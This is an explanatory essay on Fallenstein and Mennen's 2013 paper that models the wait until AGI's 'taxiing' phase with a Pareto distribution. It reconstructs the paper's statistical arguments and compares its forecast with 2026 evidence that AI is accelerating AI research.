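# Fallenstein and Mennen's "Predicting AGI: What Can We Say When We Know So Little?"

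## The paper and the question it asks

*Predicting AGI: What Can We Say When We Know So Little?* is a 2013 working paper by Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen about forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Most AGI forecasters name a year when AGI will arrive. Fallenstein and Mennen instead forecast when people will have a clear idea of how much progress AGI still needs, which would normally happen earlier. They argue that the wait until then follows a Pareto distribution, which gives very long waits a good deal of probability. Their main input is how long people had been working on AI, roughly 60 years at the time.

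### Who wrote it, and for what purpose

The publisher was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's announcement of 1 December 2013, *New Paper*, describes Fallenstein as a research associate of the institute and Mennen as a student at the University of California, Berkeley. Forecasting was a sideline for Fallenstein, whose other papers that year dealt with topics in mathematical logic, such as an infinite sequence of formal theories that each prove the next one consistent. MIRI's catalogue of publications lists the forecasting paper as a "working paper" and mentions no later journal version.

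Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, counted "Predicting AGI" among four strategic and expository papers that the institute published directly in 2013. The other three were Eliezer Yudkowsky's paper on the economics of an "intelligence explosion" (a runaway process in which AI improves AI), Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy's survey of responses to AGI risk, and Katja Grace's measurements of how fast algorithms improve. Unlike those three, Fallenstein and Mennen's paper has no technical report number.

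MIRI used "strategic research" to mean work on how the future is likely to unfold and what people can do now to improve it. The date of AGI matters a great deal for that work, but Muehlhauser wrote in his review of the year that easily obtained evidence that narrows down AI timelines was hard to find. He thought researchers might need to do ten doctoral theses' worth of work on such a question to get a 2:1 update, meaning evidence twice as likely under one hypothesis as under its rival. That difficulty makes a method that needs almost no evidence appealing.

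### Forecasting AI in 2013

AI forecasting was a small field, and Muehlhauser still described it that way in a 2015 report for the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (then Open Philanthropy). Much of the work came from MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and a few individuals, but confident dates were easy to find. Muehlhauser opened *When Will AI Be Created?*, a MIRI blog post of 15 May 2013, with predictions from that week's press. Kevin Drum in *Mother Jones* expected AIs as smart as humans by about 2040, and writers at *Forbes* and *The Economist* seemed roughly to agree.

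Drum had reached his date by extrapolating hardware, a very common method. The forecaster estimates how much computing a human brain does, extends the historical fall in the price of computing, and finds the year in which a machine of that power becomes affordable. The method also assumes that the necessary software will be ready at about the same time. The roboticist Hans Moravec reasoned this way in 1978. According to AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* (2015), a catalogue by a research group that studies AI timelines, Moravec expected cheap brain-equivalent hardware within ten years, and thinking machines from then on if software kept pace. By 2009 he was predicting that they would arrive well before 2050. The writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that they would arrive in less than thirty years. The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued in 2005 for 2029, believing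 that the understanding needed for the software was also growing exponentially.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, explained why they doubted the software assumption. They separated "grind" from "insight". Grind is work that can be finished with enough money and effort, and project managers predict it fairly well. Insight is an idea that nobody has had yet. Mathematicians, they noted, seldom tried to predict when someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, and AI was even harder to predict because nobody could say which insights were missing. Forecasters who argue "Moore's law, hence AI" treat AGI as pure grind. Their argument works only if they have shown that AGI needs no new insight, and Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often skipped this step.

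Armstrong and Sotala also used a collection of 257 predictions about AI, going back to 1950, compiled by researchers at MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. Of these, 95 gave a timeline. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year for human-level AI, taking the midpoint where the predictor gave a range. The years varied widely, and predictions were often fifty years apart. But they clustered in how far ahead they placed AI. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala attributed to experts, 21 put AI between 16 and 25 years after the date of the prediction, as did 13 of the 33 attributed to non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed had much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that nothing in the data distinguished experts' timelines from amateurs', or from past failures.

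The part about experts and amateurs rested on a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the public dataset has no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each predictor arrived at a date, with "expert authority" as one possible value. An AI researcher who offered a model or an argument could therefore count as a non-expert, and Kurzweil and Moravec, among others, were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

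Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the kind of person who had made them. The share that put AI 10 to 25 years ahead was 54% among AGI specialists, 47% among futurists, 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among everyone else. Some of the clustering remains, mostly among AGI specialists and futurists, though these percentages come from small numbers of predictions. The finding that experts do no better than non-experts no longer holds. The wide scatter of dates is the result that matters for Fallenstein and Mennen's premise that people knew very little, and it never depended on the mislabelled column.

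Two other collections of predictions support the same conclusion. In the edited version of the data described in AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, predictions made before and after 2000 place AI about the same number of years ahead. If forecasters had been converging on a real date, the later predictions should have left fewer years. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled four groups, most of them AI researchers, about when a machine could do most human professions as well as a typical human. The median respondent gave a 10% chance by 2022, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. Those dates span half a century, and only 31% of the people polled responded, according to AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*.

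Muehlhauser's own post was a case for uncertainty. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, part of an online guide to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, gives the argument in outline. Muehlhauser suspected that the polls had sampled too many optimists. He thought hardware trends a poor guide because software was the bottleneck, and software progress is itself jumpy and hard to measure. Events such as an end to Moore's law or a social collapse could upset any extrapolation. He ended up unwilling to be confident that human-level AI would take less than 30 years, and equally unwilling to be confident that it would take more than a hundred. (Usage has shifted a good deal since. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work, about twenty years ahead, serves as an example of a *long* timeline.)

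Despite such wide uncertainty, Muehlhauser recommended making quantitative forecasts and watching for concrete signposts. Others at MIRI had begun work on quantitative forecasting some years earlier. In *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*, Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009) wanted to replace stories about the future with heavy-tailed probability distributions, which give extreme outcomes an appreciable probability. They built a web application, The Uncertain Future, that took users through a structured model of possible AI timelines. Fallenstein and Mennen also chose a heavy-tailed distribution, for a single event.

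### From takeoff to taxiing

In the passage of their introduction that MIRI quotes, Fallenstein and Mennen say they will try to predict when "we will have a clear idea of how much further progress is needed", rather than when AGI will arrive. They describe this as predicting when AI "will start taxiing to the runway", whereas other forecasters predict when it will take off. AGI could still be a long way off at that point, but people would be able to tell how far.

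The change of question suits a forecaster who has very little evidence. In 2013 the time needed to reach AGI could be divided into two periods, the time until people understood what remained to be done and the time they would then need to do it. Nobody could say much about the length of the second period, because nobody knew what the work was. The one solid fact about the first was that it had lasted some 60 years and was not over.

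Another reason to prefer taxiing as the target follows from its definition. Forecasting from elapsed time alone makes sense only if the forecaster has no better information about the event, and for AGI itself there was better information. If nobody in 2013 could say what was missing, AGI in 2014 was less likely than a calculation from the 60-year wait alone would suggest, because some visible progress would probably have come first. The discovery that makes the remaining work clear needs much less visible progress beforehand, and somebody might make it next month. In Armstrong and Sotala's terms, taxiing begins roughly when people have the missing insights and the rest is grind, which they can schedule.

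It helps to distinguish three events. Taxiing begins when people know how much progress AGI still needs. AGI is near when little time remains, whether or not anyone is aware of it. AGI arrives when the machine exists. Taxiing could begin long before AGI is near. For example, Armstrong and Sotala thought whole brain emulation, the plan to scan a human brain and simulate it on a computer, was one of the few routes whose proponents had made a convincing case that only grind remained. If the whole field came to agree with them, and engineers worked out that the scanners and computers would take another forty years, taxiing would have begun forty years before AGI. AGI could also be near for some time and then arrive with hardly any taxiing beforehand, because a laboratory might stumble on it by a method that few people expected to work.

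In its list of timeline analyses, AI Impacts describes the paper as modelling the time until "a clear sign that human-level AI is imminent", with a median of about 60 years. Such a sign would count as taxiing, since anyone who has it knows that little progress remains. But taxiing also includes cases where people see clearly that AGI is still a long way off, such as the forty-year emulation programme, and the summary leaves these out. Someone who takes the paper's median as the time until AGI is imminent will therefore tend to expect it too soon, and someone who takes it as the time until AGI itself will be too early by even more. Both mistakes are easy to make, because almost everything else on the list is a forecast of human-level AI.

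An online bibliography's machine-written abstract for Fallenstein and Mennen (2013), *Predicting AGI*, gives another interpretation of taxiing, likening it to the research community having a clear path to AGI. This is not quite the authors' definition either, because a community can know the path without knowing its length. The abstract deserves limited trust, since the same bibliography's machine-written abstract for Muehlhauser (2013), *When will AI be created?*, is about approaches to building safe AGI, which is not that paper's topic.

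The mention of a community draws attention to the word "we" in the paper's definition of taxiing. Kurzweil presumably felt in 2005 that he had a clear idea of how much progress remained. If one confident person were enough, taxiing would have begun decades before the paper. The premise that it had not begun by 2013 makes sense only if "we" means something like informed people in general, and if they have good grounds for their clear idea.

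### Elapsed time, survival and hazard

Statisticians describe waits of this kind with two functions. For a passenger at a bus stop with no timetable, the survival function gives the probability that the bus has still not come after a given time. The hazard rate is the chance that the bus comes in the next minute, given that it has not come yet. If the hazard rate is 10% in every minute, the probability of still waiting is 90% after one minute, 81% after two and about 35% after ten.

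With a steady hazard, the time already spent waiting doesn't change the chance of a bus in the next minute. It is 10% for a passenger who has waited ten minutes and for one who has just arrived. If buses ran at fixed ten-minute intervals, the hazard would rise during the wait. The hazard can also fall, for example if the passenger thinks there is a 50% chance that the company has withdrawn the route. The chance of a bus in the first minute is then half of 10%, or 5%. After ten minutes with no bus, withdrawal looks more likely, so the chance for the next minute falls to about 2.6%. After twenty minutes it is about 1.1%, even though the buses, if there are any, are as frequent as before.

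In Fallenstein and Mennen's problem, the arrival of the bus stands for the beginning of taxiing, when people first have a clear idea of how much progress AGI requires. The time already spent waiting, *T*, is the number of years since the field of AI began. In 2013 that was 57 years counting from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, or 63 counting from Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence, so 60 is a fair round figure. The further time, *t*, is the number of years after the forecast. For a forecaster in 2013, the survival function was the probability that taxiing would still not have begun *t* years later, given that it had not begun in the first *T* years. Like the passenger, the forecaster had no timetable and could not be sure that the bus was running. To turn 60 years of waiting into probabilities, the forecaster had to decide how quickly the hazard falls as the wait grows.

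## Three arguments for a Pareto distribution

In a Pareto distribution the hazard falls in inverse proportion to the total wait. If taxiing has still not begun after 120 years of AI research, the chance that it begins in the following year is about half what it was after 60. For a forecaster who has already waited *T* years, the survival function is

P(at least *t* more years) = (*T* / (*T* + *t*))^α

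and the hazard *t* years after the forecast is α/(*T* + *t*) per year. A larger exponent α means a higher hazard and a shorter wait.

| α | Chance of waiting at least *T* more years | Median further wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 71% | 3*T* |
| 1 | 50% | *T* |
| 2 | 25% | 0.41*T* |

AI Impacts gives the paper's median as about 60 years, which fits α = 1. To update the forecast after 20 more years without taxiing, the forecaster keeps the same formula and replaces *T* = 60 with *T* = 80.

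The machine-written abstract for Fallenstein and Mennen's paper lists three justifications for giving the wait a Pareto distribution: dimensional analysis, "connections to stable distributions", and Laplace's rule of succession with an unknown hazard rate. It gives no derivations. Those below are reconstructed from standard mathematics and other authors' work, and may differ from the paper's own.

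### No special time scale

Dimensional analysis draws conclusions from units. A probability has no units, while *T* and *t* are both in years. If *T* is the only length of time the forecaster knows anything about, the chance of waiting *t* more years can depend only on the ratio of *t* to *T*. Otherwise, switching from years to months would change the forecast. So some function *g*(*c*) gives the chance that a wait of *T* years will grow to *c* times its present length.

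Units alone barely constrain *g*, but it must be a power law if the forecaster also uses the same *g* at every stage of the wait. To reach six times its present length, a wait must first double and then triple. The chance of tripling is the same after the doubling as it was before, so *g*(6) = *g*(2) × *g*(3). In general *g*(*ab*) = *g*(*a*) × *g*(*b*), and the only decreasing functions that satisfy this are powers, *g*(*c*) = *c*^(−α). Since *c* is (*T* + *t*)/*T*, this is the Pareto formula.

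*Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* contains a similar proof for probability densities and illustrates it with computer files. If 2-kilobyte files are a quarter as common as 1-kilobyte files, then in a scale-free distribution 2-megabyte files are also a quarter as common as 1-megabyte files. An exponential distribution is not scale-free. With a half-life of 20 years, a wait that has lasted 20 years has a 50% chance of doubling, but one that has lasted 60 years has a 12.5% chance.

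The argument leaves α open, because the reasoning would be the same whether the chance of doubling were 50% or 90%. The physicist Carlton Caves obtained α = 1 by making two further assumptions in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000). He assumed that the process was equally likely to have started at any date, and that the joint probability density of past and future durations stays the same when both are scaled by the same factor. The density for the total duration must then be proportional to 1/(duration)², which means α = 1. The assumption about starting dates fits AI poorly, since the field could hardly have begun before there were computers.

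Dimensional analysis stops working once the forecaster knows of another relevant time scale. Caves imagined a prisoner who knows that poison gas will fill the room 30 minutes after a timer starts, and who wakes to find that the timer has run for 20. The prisoner has exactly ten minutes left, but with α = 1 the formula gives a two-thirds chance of at least ten more minutes and an even chance of at least twenty.

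Even a vague time scale can change the predictions a lot. The journal *Nature* was 123 years old in 1993, so with α = 1 it had a 50% chance of lasting another 123 years and a 20% chance of lasting another 492. Caves then tried a hazard that falls only as the inverse square root of age and includes a 60-year time scale, roughly a human lifetime. The two chances dropped to 31% and 3%. The dimensional argument therefore doesn't hold for someone who believes that scientific problems like AI usually take a few decades, because that belief supplies such a time scale.

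### Sums of heavy-tailed waits

Taxiing might depend on a series of discoveries, each possible only after the one before. The total wait would then be the sum of many smaller waits, and stable distributions describe such sums.

If the smaller waits are independent and have finite variance, the central limit theorem applies, and their sum approaches a normal distribution, in which extremely long waits are vanishingly rare. The theorem fails when the individual waits have such heavy tails that the chance of exceeding *x* years falls only as *x*^(−α), with α below 2. A more general theorem then applies, and the sums approach a stable distribution after suitable rescaling. The sum of two independent draws from a stable distribution has the same distribution as a single draw, apart from a stretch and a shift. The upper tail of this stable distribution falls with the same power α as the tails of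 the individual waits.

With heavy tails, a very long total nearly always comes from one very long step. For *n* steps, the chance that the total exceeds some large *x* is therefore about *n* times the chance that a single step does. Adding steps multiplies the tail probability by a constant factor but doesn't change the exponent.

Waiting times cannot be negative, and a stable distribution can be limited to positive values only if its exponent α is below 1. For α between 1 and 2, even the most skewed stable distribution gives some probability to negative values. Such a distribution describes how far a total deviates from a growing central value, rather than the total itself.

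A well-known positive case is the Lévy distribution, with α = 1/2, which describes how long a continuous random walk takes to first reach a given level. Reaching a level twice as far away takes two such waits in a row, and their sum has the same distribution as four times a single wait. Ord (2023) reports in *The Lindy Effect* that the essayist Nassim Taleb proposed this mechanism for the survival of things whose robustness drifts at random until it hits a floor. Under this mechanism, the median remaining life is three times the present age.

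The argument from stable distributions is rather weak support for a Pareto distribution, because it assumes that the individual steps already have power-law tails. A forecaster who gives them finite variance gets a normal distribution instead. Even with power-law steps, only the tail of the total is a power law, since the sum of two Pareto waits is not exactly Pareto. The argument does offer some reassurance that the exponent does not depend on how many steps taxiing requires. Another problem is that α = 1 is just outside the range in which a stable distribution can allow only positive waits.

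### Laplace's rule and an unknown hazard rate

The argument from Laplace's rule explains how a power law could arise. In 1814, Pierre-Simon Laplace considered an urn with an unknown mixture of black and white balls. Someone draws a ball and puts it back *n* times, and every ball is white. If all mixtures were equally likely at the outset, the chance that the next ball is black is 1/(*n* + 2). If each year of AI research is a draw and the start of taxiing is a black ball, then after 60 years without taxiing, the chance that it starts in the next year is 1/62. The chance of drawing at least *m* more white balls in a row is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1).

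Laplace's rule gives different answers depending on how long a period counts as one draw. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagined two seismologists in a region that has had no earthquakes for a decade. One counts the decade as one draw and gets a 2/3 chance of another quiet decade. The other counts it as ten one-year draws and gets 11/21, or about 52%. They disagree because, before seeing any data, the first would have given a quiet decade a chance of 1/2 and the second a chance of 1/11.

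Using continuous time removes the need to choose a trial. Suppose the hazard rate λ is constant but unknown. For a given λ, the chance of waiting at least *t* more years is e^(−λ*t*). The forecaster represents uncertainty about λ with a gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to λ^(*a*−1) e^(−*b*λ) for some positive numbers *a* and *b*.

1. After *T* years without the event, multiply each weight by e^(−λ*T*), the chance of so long a wait at that rate. The new weights are proportional to λ^(*a*−1) e^(−(*b*+*T*)λ).
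2. Average e^(−λ*t*) over the new weights. The integral of λ^(*a*−1) e^(−*s*λ) over all positive λ is a constant divided by *s*^*a*, and the constant cancels, leaving

P(at least *t* more years) = ((*b* + *T*) / (*b* + *T* + *t*))^*a*

This is the Pareto formula, with α equal to *a* and with *b* years added to the elapsed time. *Survival Times and Probabilities*, an online note about how long a web service is likely to last, works through the case *a* = 1 and finds that the prior acts like extra years of survival. The prior has little effect when *b* is small compared with *T*.

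In this model, the forecaster's average hazard rate falls even though no individual rate does. A long wait makes the high rates less likely, much as it led the bus passenger to suspect that the route no longer existed. Ord describes the fall as a change in the observer, not in the object.

The value of α now depends on how much weight the forecaster gives to very low rates. One natural choice is a weight proportional to 1/λ, which stays the same whether time is measured in days or centuries. It gives rates between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 per year the same total weight as rates between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and so on without end. In the gamma family it corresponds to *a* = 0 and *b* = 0. But with *a* = 0, the formula gives a probability of 1 that the event won't happen during any further wait, however long. This is because the total weight near zero is infinite, and 60 years without success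 is hardly any evidence against a rate of one in a million years.

A single observed success would fix this, because it multiplies each weight by λ and raises *a* to 1. After *S* successes in *T* years, the chance of no successes in the next *t* years is (1 + *t*/*T*)^(−*S*). For taxiing, no success could have been observed, because the forecast event had not yet happened.

Sevilla and Erdil therefore recommend adding one "virtual success", which gives (1 + *t*/*T*)^(−1), the Pareto formula with α = 1. They reach the same result in two other ways. In the first, the seismologists divide their decade into ever smaller trials, and the chance of another quiet decade falls from 67% to 52% and then approaches 50%, matching the formula. The second uses a simplified form of Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction that favours short computer programs. A program that prints *k* zeros and then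 switches to ones gets a weight of about 1/*k*², and after a long run of zeros the chance that the run will at least double is again 50%.

Both calculations assume that the event will happen eventually. Taking the limit of ever smaller trials also implies a strange prior. With *N* trials in the decade, Laplace's rule gives a prior chance of 1/(*N* + 1) that the decade passes without the event, and this chance approaches zero as *N* grows. A forecaster who reasoned this way in 1956 would have expected taxiing almost at once. Sevilla and Erdil accept that the virtual success makes low rates artificially unlikely, and they warn against using the rule when there are good reasons to expect a long wait. Tom Davidson also criticizes Laplace's rule as a guide to AI timelines for its expectations about the early years.

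### Gott's argument and the Lindy effect

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott III reached the formula with α = 1 through a much shorter argument. When he visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, Gott reasoned that the timing of his trip was not special, so it had a 50% chance of falling in the middle half of the Wall's existence. Since the Wall was eight years old, this gave a 50% chance that it would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later, and Gott published the method in 1993. In general, the chance that something's remaining lifetime is at least *Y* times its present age is 1/(1 + *Y*). Gott called the idea the Copernican principle, after the astronomical assumption that humans do not occupy a special place.

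The method seems to have a good record. Gott applied it to 44 plays running on and off Broadway on the day his paper appeared. By 2016, Ord reports, 42 had closed, all within Gott's 95% intervals. But the intervals were enormous. Caves noted that the one for *Cats* ran from 100 more days to 415 more years.

Caves returned to the subject in 2008 and argued that the derivation fails once the age is known. In a large group of dogs, about half are in the first half of their lives, but this does not mean that a dog known to be 13 has an even chance of reaching 26. The forecaster should take what they already believed about dogs' lifespans and rule out those under 13 years. In 1999 Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of six dogs over ten years old, at 2:1 in Gott's favour, that it would not live to twice its age. Gott declined, replying that the rule applied only to a dog chosen at random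 from the full list of 24. All six dogs had died by 2008.

Gott also made a Bayesian argument. It gives each possible total duration *D* a weight of 1/*D*, then divides by *D* again because a visitor at a random moment is less likely to find a long-lasting thing at any particular age. Caves replied that such a visitor is also more likely to find a long-lasting thing still in existence, and that the two effects cancel. Without the second division, the 1/*D* weights give no usable forecast, for the same reason that 1/λ gives none for hazard rates.

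This also affects Laplace's rule. Sevilla and Erdil mention in a note that their virtual success has the same effect as assuming that an observer is equally likely to look at any moment, which is Gott's premise. The agreement between Gott's rule and the virtual success is therefore weaker evidence for α = 1 than it first appears. Caves did accept Gott's rule where nobody can identify a time scale, so the case for it again rests on dimensional analysis.

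The same mathematics appears in the Lindy effect, the tendency of things that have lasted longer to have longer futures. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named it in 1982 after an anecdote about comedians' careers and Lindy's Deli. In Taleb's version, a book that has been in print for forty years can expect another forty. Ord points out that "expect" could refer to the median or the mean. If the median remaining life always equals the present age, α is 1 and the mean is infinite. If the mean remaining life always equals the present age, α is 2.

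*Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signals from alien technology might last, derives a power law from the version of Lindy's law that uses the mean. If the mean remaining life is *p* times the present age, the exponent must be 1 + 1/*p*, which is always above 1. A stable distribution with only positive waits needs an exponent below 1, so a forecaster cannot assume both that distribution and this version of Lindy's law.

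Ord also examined how widely the argument from an unknown hazard rate applies, by giving equal weight to every constant rate between zero and some maximum *K*. The average survival curve is then (1 − e^(−*Kt*))/(*Kt*), where *t* is the time since the process began. For large *t*, this is close to 1/(*Kt*), a power law with α = 1. No virtual success is needed, but the equal weighting has a similar effect, since it gives low rates far less weight than weighting by 1/λ does.

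The result holds only if rates arbitrarily close to zero are possible. If the forecaster is certain the rate exceeds some minimum, the tail eventually becomes exponential. With a minimum of 1% a year, for instance, the median further wait never exceeds 69 years, however long the wait has already been.

If the hazard grows as a power of time, *t*^β, and only its overall size is unknown, Ord still finds a power law, with α = β + 1. A hazard proportional to time therefore gives α = 2. But if the hazard grows exponentially, the heavy tail disappears. This seriously limits the argument for AI, because a field whose workforce or computing power grows by a steady percentage each year might well have such a hazard. For example, suppose the hazard grows by 5% a year and its initial size could lie anywhere in a wide range starting at zero. After 60 years without taxiing, the median further wait is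 about 13 years, compared with 60 for a constant hazard.

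## What the model predicts, and how the years since 2013 compare

With *T* = 60 and α = 1, the chance that taxiing begins within *t* years is *t*/(60 + *t*). For a forecaster in 2013, this meant a 14% chance within 10 years, 33% within 30 and 50% within 60. The chance that taxiing would begin between 40 and 90 years later was 60/100 − 60/150, or 20%.

The median wait is 60 years, but the most likely single year for AGI to arrive is the first, at 1.6%, compared with 0.4% for the sixty-first. The distribution is very wide, with a 10% chance of a wait under 7 years and a 10% chance of one over 540.

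AI Impacts cautions that the paper's median depends on the exact distribution. The machine-written abstract for Fallenstein and Mennen's paper gives the same 20% figure for years 40 to 90. This only weakly confirms α = 1, because α = 2 also gives 20%, and because the abstract includes another figure that no Pareto distribution could produce together with this one.

The results change a great deal with the exponent, and sometimes with the start date:

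| Elapsed time and exponent | Median further wait | Within 10 years | Within 30 years | Years 40 to 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *T* = 60, α = 1/2 | 180 years | 7% | 18% | 14% |
| *T* = 60, α = 1 | 60 years | 14% | 33% | 20% |
| *T* = 60, α = 2 | 25 years | 27% | 56% | 20% |
| *T* = 57, α = 1 | 57 years | 15% | 34% | 20% |
| *T* = 63, α = 1 | 63 years | 14% | 32% | 20% |
| *T* = 13, α = 1 | 13 years | 43% | 70% | 12% |

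The prediction is almost the same whether one counts from Turing's paper or from the Dartmouth workshop. The last row is for someone who thinks that most early AI research had narrower aims and that serious work on AGI began only around 2000. The formula allows that start date, which cuts the median from 60 years to 13.

### The case for short-term strategies

In the passage that MIRI quotes, Fallenstein and Mennen conclude that short-term strategies for making AGI "Friendly" deserve much more weight under a Pareto distribution than under a less skewed one with the same median, such as a normal distribution. "Friendly" is MIRI's term for AI whose goals are good for humanity.

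Suppose two forecasters in 2013 agreed on a median of 60 years, but one used the Pareto distribution and the other a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20 years. The first would give taxiing a 14% chance of beginning within 10 years, and the second would give it 0.6%. The second forecaster could reasonably ignore a plan that would help only if taxiing began by 2023, but the first could not.

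The size of this contrast depends on which distribution the Pareto is compared with. Doubling the normal distribution's standard deviation to 40 years raises its chance for the first decade to about 4%, leaving out the part of the curve before 2013. An exponential distribution with a 60-year median gives 11%, close to the Pareto figure. So the case for short-term strategies depends mostly on the hazard not starting out very low, and hardly at all on the heavy tail. The heavy tail does add to the case for very long-term work, because the Pareto forecaster gives a 33% chance to a wait of more than 120 years, while a forecaster using the original normal distribution gives about 0.1%.

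The choice between strategies depends on how much each would achieve as well as how likely it is to be useful. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) uses "leverage" to mean a strategy's expected impact if a given timeline turns out to be correct, and says that planners need both the leverage and the probability. Suppose one project helps only if taxiing begins within 10 years, and another only if it takes more than 30. Under the Pareto distribution, their chances of being useful are 14% and 67%, so the short-term project must do nearly five times as much good when it works to match the long-term one. Under the normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20, it must do about 150 times as much. The short-term project is therefore far easier to justify under the Pareto distribution, but the long-term one could still be better.

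People often argue that work aimed at short timelines has more leverage. A version of the same Forethought note, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, says the arguments for this are important but miss major considerations on the other side. Ord gives examples in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. Founding a research field or training students achieves little in three years but can compound over fifteen. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real impact, and gives transformative AI (AI that changes the world dramatically) about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving by then, so the book would probably be in time. Ord still recommends that governments and academics hedge more against early arrival, since that is when the world would be least prepared. Ord thinks the people who already specialise in AI risk may have hedged enough, and that some may be betting on short timelines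 outright.

Using taxiing as the event further complicates the argument. If taxiing began early and showed that AGI was 40 years off, people would know they had plenty of time for slow projects. Short-term strategies are urgent only if AGI follows soon after taxiing begins, and the distribution contains no information about how soon it would follow.

### Has taxiing begun?

With α = 1, the model gave an 18% chance that taxiing would begin by December 2026, 13 years after the paper. The chance was 9% with α = 1/2 and 32% with α = 2. Taxiing has begun if informed people have good grounds for a clear idea of how much progress remains.

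The best evidence that they might comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Anthropic is one of the leading AI companies. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying internal benchmark results, computing and staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

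If AI is doing much of the work of improving AI, forecasters can measure that contribution and extrapolate it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, did so. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. The calculation has several steps:

1. Overall progress comes partly from larger training runs and partly from better algorithms. If training runs keep growing at the old rate, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
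2. Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power is fixed, labour must speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining the pace requires more labour still, perhaps ten times the original amount.

Anthropic's staff informally estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times, close to Cotra's result. Cotra's naive extrapolation, which assumes the acceleration compounds, leads to superintelligence within a year.

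But the calculation squares any error in its starting figure. METR's estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and Lorica notes that it fell to 1.4 when other companies' models were included. Starting from 1.4, Cotra's first two steps give a speed-up in labour of only about three times. Outsiders also cannot check most of the case for the higher figure. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and even the people who saw the redacted evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

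Forecasts from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, show how unsettled expectations were during 2026. In April, Kokotajlo (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August the group reported that its timelines had become only slightly shorter. Extrapolations from the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, from how much AI speeds up programmers and from company revenue had given similar dates, and the group felt somewhat more confident.

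Three months later, METR's assessment changed those forecasts sharply. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed development. A company with such a system would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given this milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. METR's report alone roughly halved the expected wait, which had been more than two years. If full-time AI forecasters could be that wrong about the remaining distance, it is hard to say that informed people in general had a clear idea of it in August.

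Some observers were less surprised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, made only minor updates, and pointed out that people inside the companies had been saying for some time that automation was close. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) But Mowshowitz also noted that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. A few people may well have had an accurate picture, but as with Kurzweil in 2005, that isn't enough for taxiing.

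People may be able to date the start of taxiing only in retrospect, because its definition is vague. Even with a much more clearly defined threshold, Anthropic and its reviewers could not easily tell when AI had crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

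The most important disagreement for taxiing is about what work remains after AI research is automated. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR's findings are little evidence about the step from a superhuman AI researcher to an AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. People with long timelines often expect that step to be slow because AI systems will need data from other fields, which takes time to collect. Tadepalli finds this plausible and says that METR's evidence should not change the minds of those who believe it. He also suspects that more computing power for experiments explains part of the acceleration, which METR's analysis of *training* compute would not rule out. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, likewise updated strongly towards the early automation of AI research but only moderately towards an intelligence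 explosion afterwards.

Taxiing, as Fallenstein and Mennen defined it, had therefore probably not begun by December 2026. Forecasters had a fairly concrete idea of what automating AI research would require, but they were unsure how long it would take. They disagreed about what else AGI would need.

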